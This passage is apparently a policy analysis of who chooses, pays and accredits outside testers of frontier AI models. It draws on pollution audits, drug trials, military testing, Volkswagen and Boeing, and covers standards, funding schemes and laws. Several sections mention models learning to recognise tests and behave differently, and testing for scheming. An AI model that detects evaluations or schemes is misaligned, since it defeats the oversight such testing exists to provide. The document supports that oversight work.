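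Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over. The estimated effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it.

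### Which part of the reform mattered

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few plants to test them separately. They argue that an auditor or factory could have got around any single change on its own. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee or pass some of it back to the factory. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win customers, and without a regulated fee, an assigned auditor might not be able to afford the measurements.

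There is some indirect evidence on the separate parts. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the timing is consistent with an effect of the bonus. There is weaker evidence that firms whose work had recently been rechecked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that their work there could be checked too.

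Extra government inspections accomplished less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a second experiment, in which inspection teams roughly doubled their visits, from two to four a year. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still remained between an inspection and a penalty.

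Under both systems, auditors tested at the factory on dates arranged in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls just for that day. Reports still became much more honest. For AI, this suggests that changing who appoints and pays the tester may matter more than moving the test off the developer's computers, provided that someone else can check the result.

The comparison with AI has limits. A central fund would remove the financial pressure on testers, but METR took no money for its work on the Hugging Face attack and still worried about losing future access. Random assignment would help only if the assigned tester were guaranteed access to the model. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, far more than the number of groups that can test a frontier model well. Gujarat's regulator could shut a factory down, and an honest report to a body without such power might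 not change what a developer does.

The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that checkers could eventually collude with auditors. They estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

### Who pays for drug trials

Medical research has much more evidence on payment. Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers in its 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The papers compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. At the first ratio, if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would too. The evidence on harmful effects was too limited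 to show a difference either way.

The usual checks of a study's methods did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies randomised and followed up patients as well as the others did, and their blinding (concealing who received which treatment) was more often satisfactory. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. An outside reviewer who checked only the test procedure might well have preferred the sponsored studies.

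Sponsorship may not have caused all of this, since a company might fund trials mainly of its better drugs or compare them with weak rivals. To account for this, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) examines trials that compared exactly the same psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that its maker, Wyeth, funded alone, but in only one of three others.

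Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own maker sponsored the trial. It was the most effective drug in its trial 67% of the time, compared with 39% without the maker's sponsorship. The effect was larger when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials, where the other sponsor may be a rival, which suggests that funding from someone other than the maker is not always neutral.

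Most of the bias seems to have arisen after the trials ended. Makers were more likely to publish trials in which their drug did well, and the effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. She found no sign that companies chose patients, doses or trial lengths to favour their own drugs, although she could check only recorded features of the trials.

In 2005, leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register a trial in advance if they wanted to publish it. The sponsorship effect was significantly smaller afterwards, and smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones. Other rules and practices changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole decrease.

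This applies to AI quite directly, because a developer can also run many tests and publish the flattering ones. Meta, for example, tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena. Separate computers would not prevent this, but a public register of planned tests might, if it listed the model versions and scoring rules and required developers to report every result. A register would do less about the choice of tasks, because a developer can choose them before registering anything. It would also be harder to enforce than in medicine, because medical researchers need the journals that require registration, while an AI company can publish on its own website.

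### Separate testers in the US military

The US military tests weapons in two stages. Developmental testing happens alongside the programme that builds a weapon and helps engineers find and fix faults. Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can use the weapon effectively in realistic combat conditions. In 1983 Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee the second stage. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites scandals over inadequate testing as the reason, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam.

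The law separates this office from the people whose work it judges. Under the U.S. Code, the director is independent of the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer and can take concerns to the secretary of defence without anyone's approval. Title 10 bars the manufacturer's employees from helping to conduct the operational test of a major weapon, and the 2011 edition also barred contractors who had worked on a system from setting the criteria for judging it. In Adan and colleagues' terms, Congress took design authority away from the maker, though the armed services still host the tests.

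The evidence that this improved testing is encouraging but weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 13 cases in *Test and Evaluation* (1997) and found that the testing office's oversight had made realistic and thorough testing more likely. But an earlier GAO report, *Weapons Testing* (1988), examined six weapons and found inadequate oversight and minimal influence on major production decisions. Neither study could compare the same weapons with and without the testing office's oversight.

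The office's independence did not protect its budget. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth limited it to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support in a memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery, and he promised savings of more than $300 million a year. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* put the office's yearly cost at about $377 million.

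Albon (2025) reported in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* another possible motive for the cuts. Unnamed sources said they were at least partly a response to the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a proposed missile defence system.

The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the memo. It had recovered to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of weapons programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO warned that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify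 any case of this.

A contractor managed the office's test data, so when the Pentagon stopped the contract, staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months. The office still had its legal powers but had lost infrastructure it needed to use them, a consequence especially relevant to AI.

The Pentagon's weapons testing office has since stopped publishing its annual reports on the open web. A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to identify American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of Congress replied that the reports were unclassified and asked for them to be made public again. Outsiders can no longer easily check the office's findings.

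The military approach suits AI best where the government is buying the model. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, a memo from Apollo Research, propose using both stages to look for scheming. Agencies would first test a model in a controlled environment, then in realistic but low-stakes work, and send any worrying behaviour back to the first stage for investigation. Before testing begins, they would also write down the results they expect, which would make it harder to dismiss an awkward score as inconclusive afterwards. A company selling to the public has no equivalent customer who can insist on this. Apollo also has an interest in the proposal because it specialises in this kind of testing.

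### Volkswagen and the repeat test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that behaved differently when tested. The US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation described software that recognised an official emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and other signals, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

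Road tests exposed this after tests at a government laboratory had not. Researchers from West Virginia University, working for a nonprofit, tested two Volkswagens at a laboratory belonging to California's regulator, and both passed. The researchers then fitted the cars with portable equipment and drove them on ordinary roads, where both emitted several times the limit. Regulators investigated, and when they made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's next models, the company admitted to the software.

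The road test worked because the software did not recognise it as a test, and the researchers could run it because anyone can get a car. AI testers can do something similar after release by using a model as ordinary customers do. Before release, the developer usually supplies the access and so knows who is testing. Another difference is that Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise tests, while a model can learn to do so without anyone intending it. Punishing fraud would therefore solve less of the problem in AI, and varied, realistic tests would be needed even if the developer were honest.

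### Boeing and delegated testing

The US Federal Aviation Administration has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work, since they know the aircraft best. Under a rule adopted in 2005, approved companies could select those employees themselves. Boeing had this arrangement when it developed the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

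According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

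The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulations for its safety assessment had left out the sensor failure itself, so the pilots in them did not face the several alarms that the failure would also set off.

The choice of tester seems to have mattered here, but the missing report mattered at least as much. Boeing's own testing alerted its staff to the danger early, and an outside team might not have known to look for it. One disaster can't show that delegation usually fails, since regulators relied on it during decades in which flying became much safer. An AI developer that tests its own models has the same inside knowledge, but it usually needs no regulator's approval to release them, so even a fully reported warning might not stop a launch.

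### When nobody agrees what to measure

Pollution tests and crash tests use settled measures. Two competent people who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, so a repeat test can expose a false reading. AI testing has few such measures. METR got very different estimates from the same runs under its three scoring rules, and a second team with a different harness could honestly get another number. If a fund paid AI testers for matching a second team's results, as Gujarat's fund did with pollution testers, it would partly reward them for sharing the second team's methods and mistakes.

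The usual reply is that vague measures make separation more important because they leave more room for bias. An article in ProMarket describes research on antidepressants, chosen because patients' improvement is harder to quantify and depends more on how physicians interpret their moods. In one example, a trial sponsored by the maker of sertraline found sertraline and venlafaxine equally effective, but the trial's report recommended sertraline for its milder side effects. Venlafaxine's makers found their own drug significantly more effective. Cochrane's finding that the conclusions of sponsored studies stray from their results also fits the reply, since a conclusion usually involves more judgement than a measurement.

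Neither study compares products that are hard to measure with ones that are easy to measure, so the reply is plausible but unproven. The Gujarat study does show that a settled measure isn't enough to keep testers honest. The auditors there had exact legal limits and standard equipment but still reported 29% of readings falsely, though the exact measure helped the researchers catch them.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to copy Gujarat's accuracy bonus for AI, but it does little to justify letting developers choose and pay their testers. Repeat checks can still work for the parts of an AI test that another team can reproduce. A second team could score the same logs under the same written rule, or rerun the same harness on the same checkpoint.

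Random variation would complicate the comparison. Suppose the first team reports 2 harmful runs in 100 and the second reports 5. If the true rate were the same for both and the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time. If the second team reported 12, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time, and somebody should investigate.

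## Who appoints, pays and accredits the testers

In the Gujarat trial, factories could no longer choose or pay their own auditors. AI developers still choose most of the outsiders who test a model before release, and no regulator assigns testers or runs a fund to pay them. Proposals for making private testers more independent without building new public facilities range from minimum conditions for a single test to licences for testing organisations and new ways of paying them.

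### AEF-1, a standard written by testers

In December 2025 Conrad Stosz and colleagues published AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. The Forum is an association of twelve research organisations. Stosz is head of governance at Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) mentions that METR staff also contributed to the standard.

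AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time and does not license anyone. The tester fills in a checklist about the conditions it worked under. As Adan and colleagues summarise them, the conditions cover four subjects:

- Access: the tester can at least send the model open-ended queries, and ideally can examine its internal workings.
- Resources: the tester has enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough.
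- Freedom of analysis: the tester decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results.
- Transparency: the tester is open about its methods.

The standard also requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the tester, and that the tester disclose conflicts of interest.

An ordinary endpoint can meet the minimum for access, but getting enough time is harder. SecureBio follows AEF-1 but got four days with Astra, while the standard says an evaluation often needs 20 business days.

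The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) names METR, Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters of the AEF-1 standard. All three are testers, and people from all three helped write the standard. Developers have made no commitment to follow it.

The rules on conflicts of interest have gaps. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that the checklist question covers only jobs that staff hold at the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

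One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still no. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have volunteered the information, but a less careful tester could have left it out. A four-year disclosure rule would be easy to add, and it need not shrink the small pool of testers, since people can disclose a past job and still take part.

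AEF-1 also does not expressly ban a developer's competitor from controlling an assessor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the work. The public announcements do not show whether the investment gives Anthropic any control.

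Bak-Coleman's most serious complaint is that AEF-1 cannot correct for a tester's hope of future access. METR's account of its own work supports him. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which includes an AEF-1 checklist, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. None of them had the right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier agreements. But any company that disliked how the work was going could have withdrawn without readers finding out, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its private information.

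As with its Hugging Face report, METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced the work. It allowed companies to withdraw silently, set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good practice, but a checklist about money and employment would not reveal this kind of influence.

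### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation, or IVO, would need a licence or other official designation before it could check AI systems against set standards. California has made its Government Operations Agency responsible for designating IVOs, and Connecticut has given the job to its Department of Consumer Protection. An Ohio bill would give it to the state's attorney general, and two federal proposals would give it to CAISI or the Commerce Department.

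*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a licensing system for testers might work. The licensing body could be public, or private like ABET, the nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees, but it should not carry out evaluations itself. Each licence would cover a defined kind of work, so an organisation qualified to check AI tutors for schools would not automatically be allowed to test a model's hacking ability.

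Before testing, the IVO would write a plan that names the exact version of the system, its intended use, the methods and the evidence needed. If the developer refused to hand something over, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Otherwise, a developer could withhold unfavourable material and still pass.

The finding would apply only to the version and uses in the plan, and a regulator, court or insurer would decide what to do about it. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to focus on AI systems in their actual settings, such as a hiring tool at a particular company. That makes sense for a finished product but fits pre-release testing less well, because a general-purpose model has no settled users yet. The IVO would have to rely on the developer's description of how people will use it.

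The paper is mainly concerned with capture, in which the companies being examined come to control the system that examines them. It argues that embedded assessment makes it look normal for developers to set the terms. It also argues that current proposals let developers set the agenda by concentrating on catastrophic risks from frontier models rather than on more common harms.

Capture can also happen through shared careers and beliefs. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' staff. Kalkar and colleagues quote researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology who warn of an ideological "monoculture". *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives examples from the AI Evaluator Forum's members. One METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser at Transluce. Guidelight's chief executive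 was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

These ties are real, but a shared concern about catastrophic risk is weak evidence of capture by industry, because some of the people most worried about that risk are among the companies' harshest critics. Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest, since they work for organisations that evaluate AI in use and would probably gain from a broader market. They admit that financial conflicts are easier to manage than ideological ones, for which they recommend only more research.

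### Grading the audit

An IVO's licence would show that a tester was qualified, but readers would also need to know how much the tester had been able to see. Miles Brundage's nonprofit AVERI has proposed a way to show this. In January 2026 Brundage and more than 30 co-authors published a paper on frontier AI auditing. Brundage defines such auditing in *The Launch of AVERI* as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Such an audit is broader than a test of one model and could cover, for example, who has access to the weights or what happens after a monitor raises an alarm.

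The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is a time-limited audit. The Decoder describes it as roughly matching current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. Level 4 involves continuous checking that should still work if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper calls this "treaty-grade", meaning governments could rely on it in an international agreement.

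The levels would make reports easier to compare. At present, a developer can say that outsiders tested its model whether they spent four days sending prompts or three months inside the company. Stating the level would make the difference obvious, and an insurer or a large customer could insist on a particular one.

A high grade would not show who had picked the auditor, though, or give a developer much reason to seek one. Brundage told Fortune that "there's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts" (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026).

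### Accrediting laboratories and certifying people

Other industries already accredit test laboratories under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, which sets general requirements for their competence. An accreditation body examines a laboratory against the standard and accredits it for particular tests, so a laboratory might be accredited to measure lead in water but not pesticides in food. A similar scheme for AI might accredit one group for tests on cyber ranges and another for tests that use biology questions.

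Kalkar and colleagues argue that a laboratory's competence must be treated separately from the validity of its methods, because a laboratory may carry out a method perfectly even when the method cannot support the conclusion. An accreditor could have confirmed that METR applied each of its three scoring rules to GPT-5.6 Sol correctly, but not which result to believe. They therefore want separate institutions to study the methods themselves, as forensic scientists have done with techniques for examining evidence.

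Individual evaluators would also need certificates, perhaps renewable every two years like a common qualification for privacy professionals. To earn one, they would take proficiency tests under a related standard, ISO/IEC 17043. Some forensic laboratories mix such tests into ordinary casework so that staff do not know which cases are real. An AI accreditor could similarly give several testers a model with a planted flaw and see which of them found it.

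After licensing an IVO, the oversight body would keep checking its work by examining a random sample of its evaluations, the most consequential ones, and any that had drawn credible complaints. If a conclusion lacked support, the IVO would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and it could lose its licence after repeated failures. This is closer to Gujarat's repeat checks than accreditation alone is.

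Hardly any accreditation exists for AI evaluators. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard, covers bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, but a well-managed company can still produce a dangerous model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) examined whether AI assurance should become a profession and found the field fragmented and its efforts largely ad hoc. Kalkar and colleagues write that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying evaluators exist yet, and they want requirements phased in.

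### Who pays, and who can stop paying

A qualified tester may still hesitate to report unfavorable results if it could lose its income, so it matters a great deal who can cut off its funding.

| Source of money | Who could withdraw it | Effect on reporting bad news |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, directly | The developer, by not hiring the tester again | Strong reason to be lenient |
| A voluntary shared fund | The developers, together or one at a time | Weaker pressure from any one company, but the fund must keep its donors willing |
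| A compulsory shared fund | Lawmakers, or an administrator that stops assigning work | Little reason to please the company under test |
| Government | Ministers or lawmakers | Little commercial pressure, but possible political pressure |
| Donors | The donors | No fee to lose, but donors may have their own interests, and developers still control access |

A made-up example shows how strong the financial pressure to avoid critical reports can be. Suppose a testing firm has an 80% chance of getting another job from a developer after each one it completes. It can expect 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 more jobs. If a critical report cuts the chance of the next job to 40%, and the chance returns to 80% after that, the firm can expect 0.4 × (1 + 4) = 2. The report therefore costs the firm the expected profit from two jobs, a loss it would not face if a fund assigned testers without regard to their findings.

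The calculation also applies to an unpaid tester that wants access to the next model. The tester would expect to lose two evaluations instead of two payments.

#### Developers paying directly

A developer that pays testers directly can arrange the work quickly and hire exactly the expertise it needs. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic partnered with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026 to spin out a full-service evaluation practice. They cite the deal as an example of evaluation that a developer commissions and pays for.

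Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September, the same day that the AI Evaluator Forum published its letter. The letter says embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies or accept payment that depends on their findings. A big consulting firm has many possible ways to earn money from AI companies, so Accenture would need to show that it meets the first condition. Its size may also help, because it could stay in business without Anthropic's fees, whereas a small firm with one or two large clients might not survive losing one.

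Licensed testers face this pressure too. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new law on AI auditors, pointed out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess.

#### A shared fund

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. The fund could start without a new law, but the Forum is the developers' own industry body, and companies that join voluntarily can leave.

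Kalkar and colleagues want a compulsory fund. Companies would pay into it in advance on a sliding scale, and an administrator would choose the tester. Neither the companies nor the IVOs would help govern the administrator. IVOs would bid by submitting test plans, and a committee would rule out bidders without the necessary skills and security before comparing prices. A company could object to a tester with a documented conflict of interest or gap in its qualifications, but could not choose the replacement.

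The administrator would pay the IVO for reaching agreed milestones, such as delivering its evidence, whatever the evidence showed. The IVO would earn no bonus for a favourable report or for finding more failures. Part of the fund would go into a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the companies nor the original tester could veto spending from it.

The paper compares this with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees American auditors and gets its money from compulsory fees, and with the fees drug companies pay towards government review of their products. Neither is an exact match, because the fees pay for the body that checks the work, while public companies still hire their own auditors and drug companies still run or commission their own trials. Gujarat is a closer precedent because its central pool paid the auditors themselves.

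Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content, shows how a voluntary arrangement can partly protect a reviewer from the company that funds it. Meta put $130 million for the board's first six years into a trust that it cannot revoke, so it could not punish an unwelcome decision by taking the money back. But the board depends on Meta to top up the trust, and this dependence probably matters more as the balance falls.

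#### Government money

Taxes already pay for the UK's AISI and for CAISI. A developer cannot cut their budgets, but politicians can, as they did to the Pentagon's weapons testing office in 2025. Government pay limits can also make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the body that licenses IVOs from political shifts, budget restrictions and salary caps.

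Governments can share the cost. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers, and separate committees evaluate its projects independently of the sponsors. Britain's financial regulator can order an outside review of a firm and make the firm pay for it. It sometimes lets the firm appoint the reviewer, which would be a poor feature to copy for AI.

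#### Donors

METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but AI companies give it free access and tokens. METR says it uses these tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and that it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Refusing payment therefore removes only part of its dependence on AI companies.

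Donors may have their own interests. Many members of the AI Evaluator Forum grew with money linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. Bak-Coleman objects that the billionaires and foundations that fund some evaluators have ties to the AI industry, and that AEF-1 does not require testers to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. Donors might prefer reassuring results if they own AI shares, or alarming ones if they give because they fear AI, so it isn't obvious which way their funding would bias the results.

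AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January, out of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14. The Decoder reports that AVERI's donors include employees of leading AI companies, who Brundage said "know where the bodies are buried". Their support may show that people inside the companies want more scrutiny, but it also ties AVERI's income to people whose wealth may depend on the companies it wants audited. If AVERI published a list of its donors and their relevant holdings, readers could judge these ties for themselves.

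### Objections

These schemes need far more testers than the field has. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes companies turning to a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits. With so few available, a fund could not rotate testers much, and strict conflict-of-interest rules might disqualify the best candidate for a job. Kalkar and colleagues would let specialists join under one lead organisation and would use part of the fund for training and new entrants. That should help over several years but would not produce many experienced evaluators by the next model launch.

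Cost is a more manageable problem. Tests cost little compared with what developers spend on building models, although somebody would also have to pay for the licensing body, the administrator and the arbitrator. Time may be a bigger problem than money. Leading companies release a model about every two months, by the paper's count, and 20 business days would take up nearly half of that. Testers could save some time by starting on earlier checkpoints, as Apollo proposes, and the law could reserve full evaluations for larger changes. Some repeated testing is hard to avoid because, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out, a system that passed last month may behave differently today.

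Licensing could also create a market in which testers compete to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. The agencies' official government designation didn't prevent this, so an IVO licence would do little to prevent it if developers could still choose their testers. Assigning testers to developers would remove most of the incentive to be lenient. Where developers kept the choice, checks on finished work would make leniency riskier for testers.

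The last objection is that governments may fix standards before the science is ready. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. NIST declined to prescribe particular methods in its *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation* because they were changing too quickly. A bad method written into a licence could stay in use after it stopped being useful and give the public false confidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

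This is a good reason to leave specific benchmarks and pass marks out of the rules for now, but a much weaker reason to delay rules on who chooses the tester, what it must disclose and whether it can publish. Those rules don't depend on knowing how to measure a model's abilities. AEF-1 mostly deals with such matters. Kalkar and colleagues would add new testing requirements as researchers validated the methods, and until then would require IVOs to state when no reliable method exists. An honest tester might have to give that answer quite often, and a developer free to choose its tester could easily find another that would not.

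## Laws, bills and accords on outside testing

Hardly any laws take the choice of tester away from the developer. Most governments that have written rules on AI testing let companies check themselves, and few of the rules are binding.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the laws, guidance and strategies of places that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and Peru. It identifies 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it. Ninety involve self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with a few counted in both groups because they offer a choice. Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and two of those, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act, apply to the company that built the model. By a stricter count,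 the paper's abstract lists only the EU as imposing such a duty.

Governments that ask for outside checks have usually borrowed them from another field. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates wants financial firms' AI suppliers to have a yearly outside cybersecurity review. Japan puts testing requirements into its purchasing rules, which bind only companies that sell to the government. Another 23 provisions set up institutes, toolkits or standards programmes but don't require anyone to be tested. The UK's AISI has no statutory mandate, so Anthropic broke no British testing law when it released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access.

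The count is better evidence of how governments write rules than of how much testing happens. It gives a sentence in a strategy document the same weight as an article of EU law, and it leaves out defence and national security, where governments may do a lot of unpublished testing.

### The European Union

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations. It does not require outsiders to do the evaluation.

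Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can itself evaluate a model to check compliance when the company's documents leave doubt, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access through an API or by other means, including to source code. Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

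On paper, the EU can get access to a model and pick the tester, while AISI needs the developer's consent for both. But Schwab and colleagues describe the EU's powers as post-market supervision. They help most after a release, when the developer has already made the decision that a pre-release test should inform. The EU's cybersecurity agency spent months negotiating for access to Mythos 5, which suggests that these powers haven't yet given European officials much leverage before a launch.

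The EU's Code of Practice goes further on outside testing. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter, which Charnock and colleagues quote, commits signatories to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct model evaluations. The two main exceptions are for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, and for a company that looked early for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

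The company still chooses the evaluators, and the code binds only companies that sign it. A company may rely on the code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act, but only a formal European standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and no such standard exists for general-purpose models.

Public testing facilities are at an earlier stage. The Commission has promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity, including for cybersecurity, by 2027. The AI Office also checks some systems built on general-purpose models before those systems are released, but these checks don't cover the underlying models.

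### Illinois and California

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, became law in July 2026. It applies to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train a model using more than 10^26 operations. From 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's main section.

That section requires developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The auditor checks whether they did so and assesses their internal controls. The auditor does not have to run a model, and a company with a weak framework could do well in the audit by following it.

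The developer picks the auditor and pays the fee, which can't depend on the result. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, it could not hire Goodfire for this audit, although OpenAI could. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would disqualify a firm like Accenture. The Act also does not prevent a developer from replacing an auditor whose last report was unwelcome.

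Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require them to read the documents on its premises and can restrict notes and copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, with reasons for the redactions. It also sends the redacted copy to the state. The audit provision gives the auditor no right to publish its own account, so METR's voluntary agreement with Anthropic gives it better publication terms than Illinois law will give an auditor.

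Companies can release a system before the audit. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company covered, $3 million is at most 0.6% of annual revenue.

Two less prominent provisions of the law should help outside testers. Giving someone a model to evaluate does not count as "deploying" it, so a developer can give testers early access without triggering the duty to publish. When a large developer releases a model, it must state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

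California's two new laws regulate the testers, not the developers. Kalkar and colleagues explain that SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets organisations apply for official designation as independent verification organisations (IVOs), but no company has to use one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut will approve up to five IVOs in a pilot that gives companies an incentive to use them. A company that passes an IVO's checks can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. This could create demand for verification, but the companies that most want legal protection may also look for the most lenient verifier.

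### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill would go further than Illinois's law and might displace it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House in July. It would create two levels of outside review, both for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

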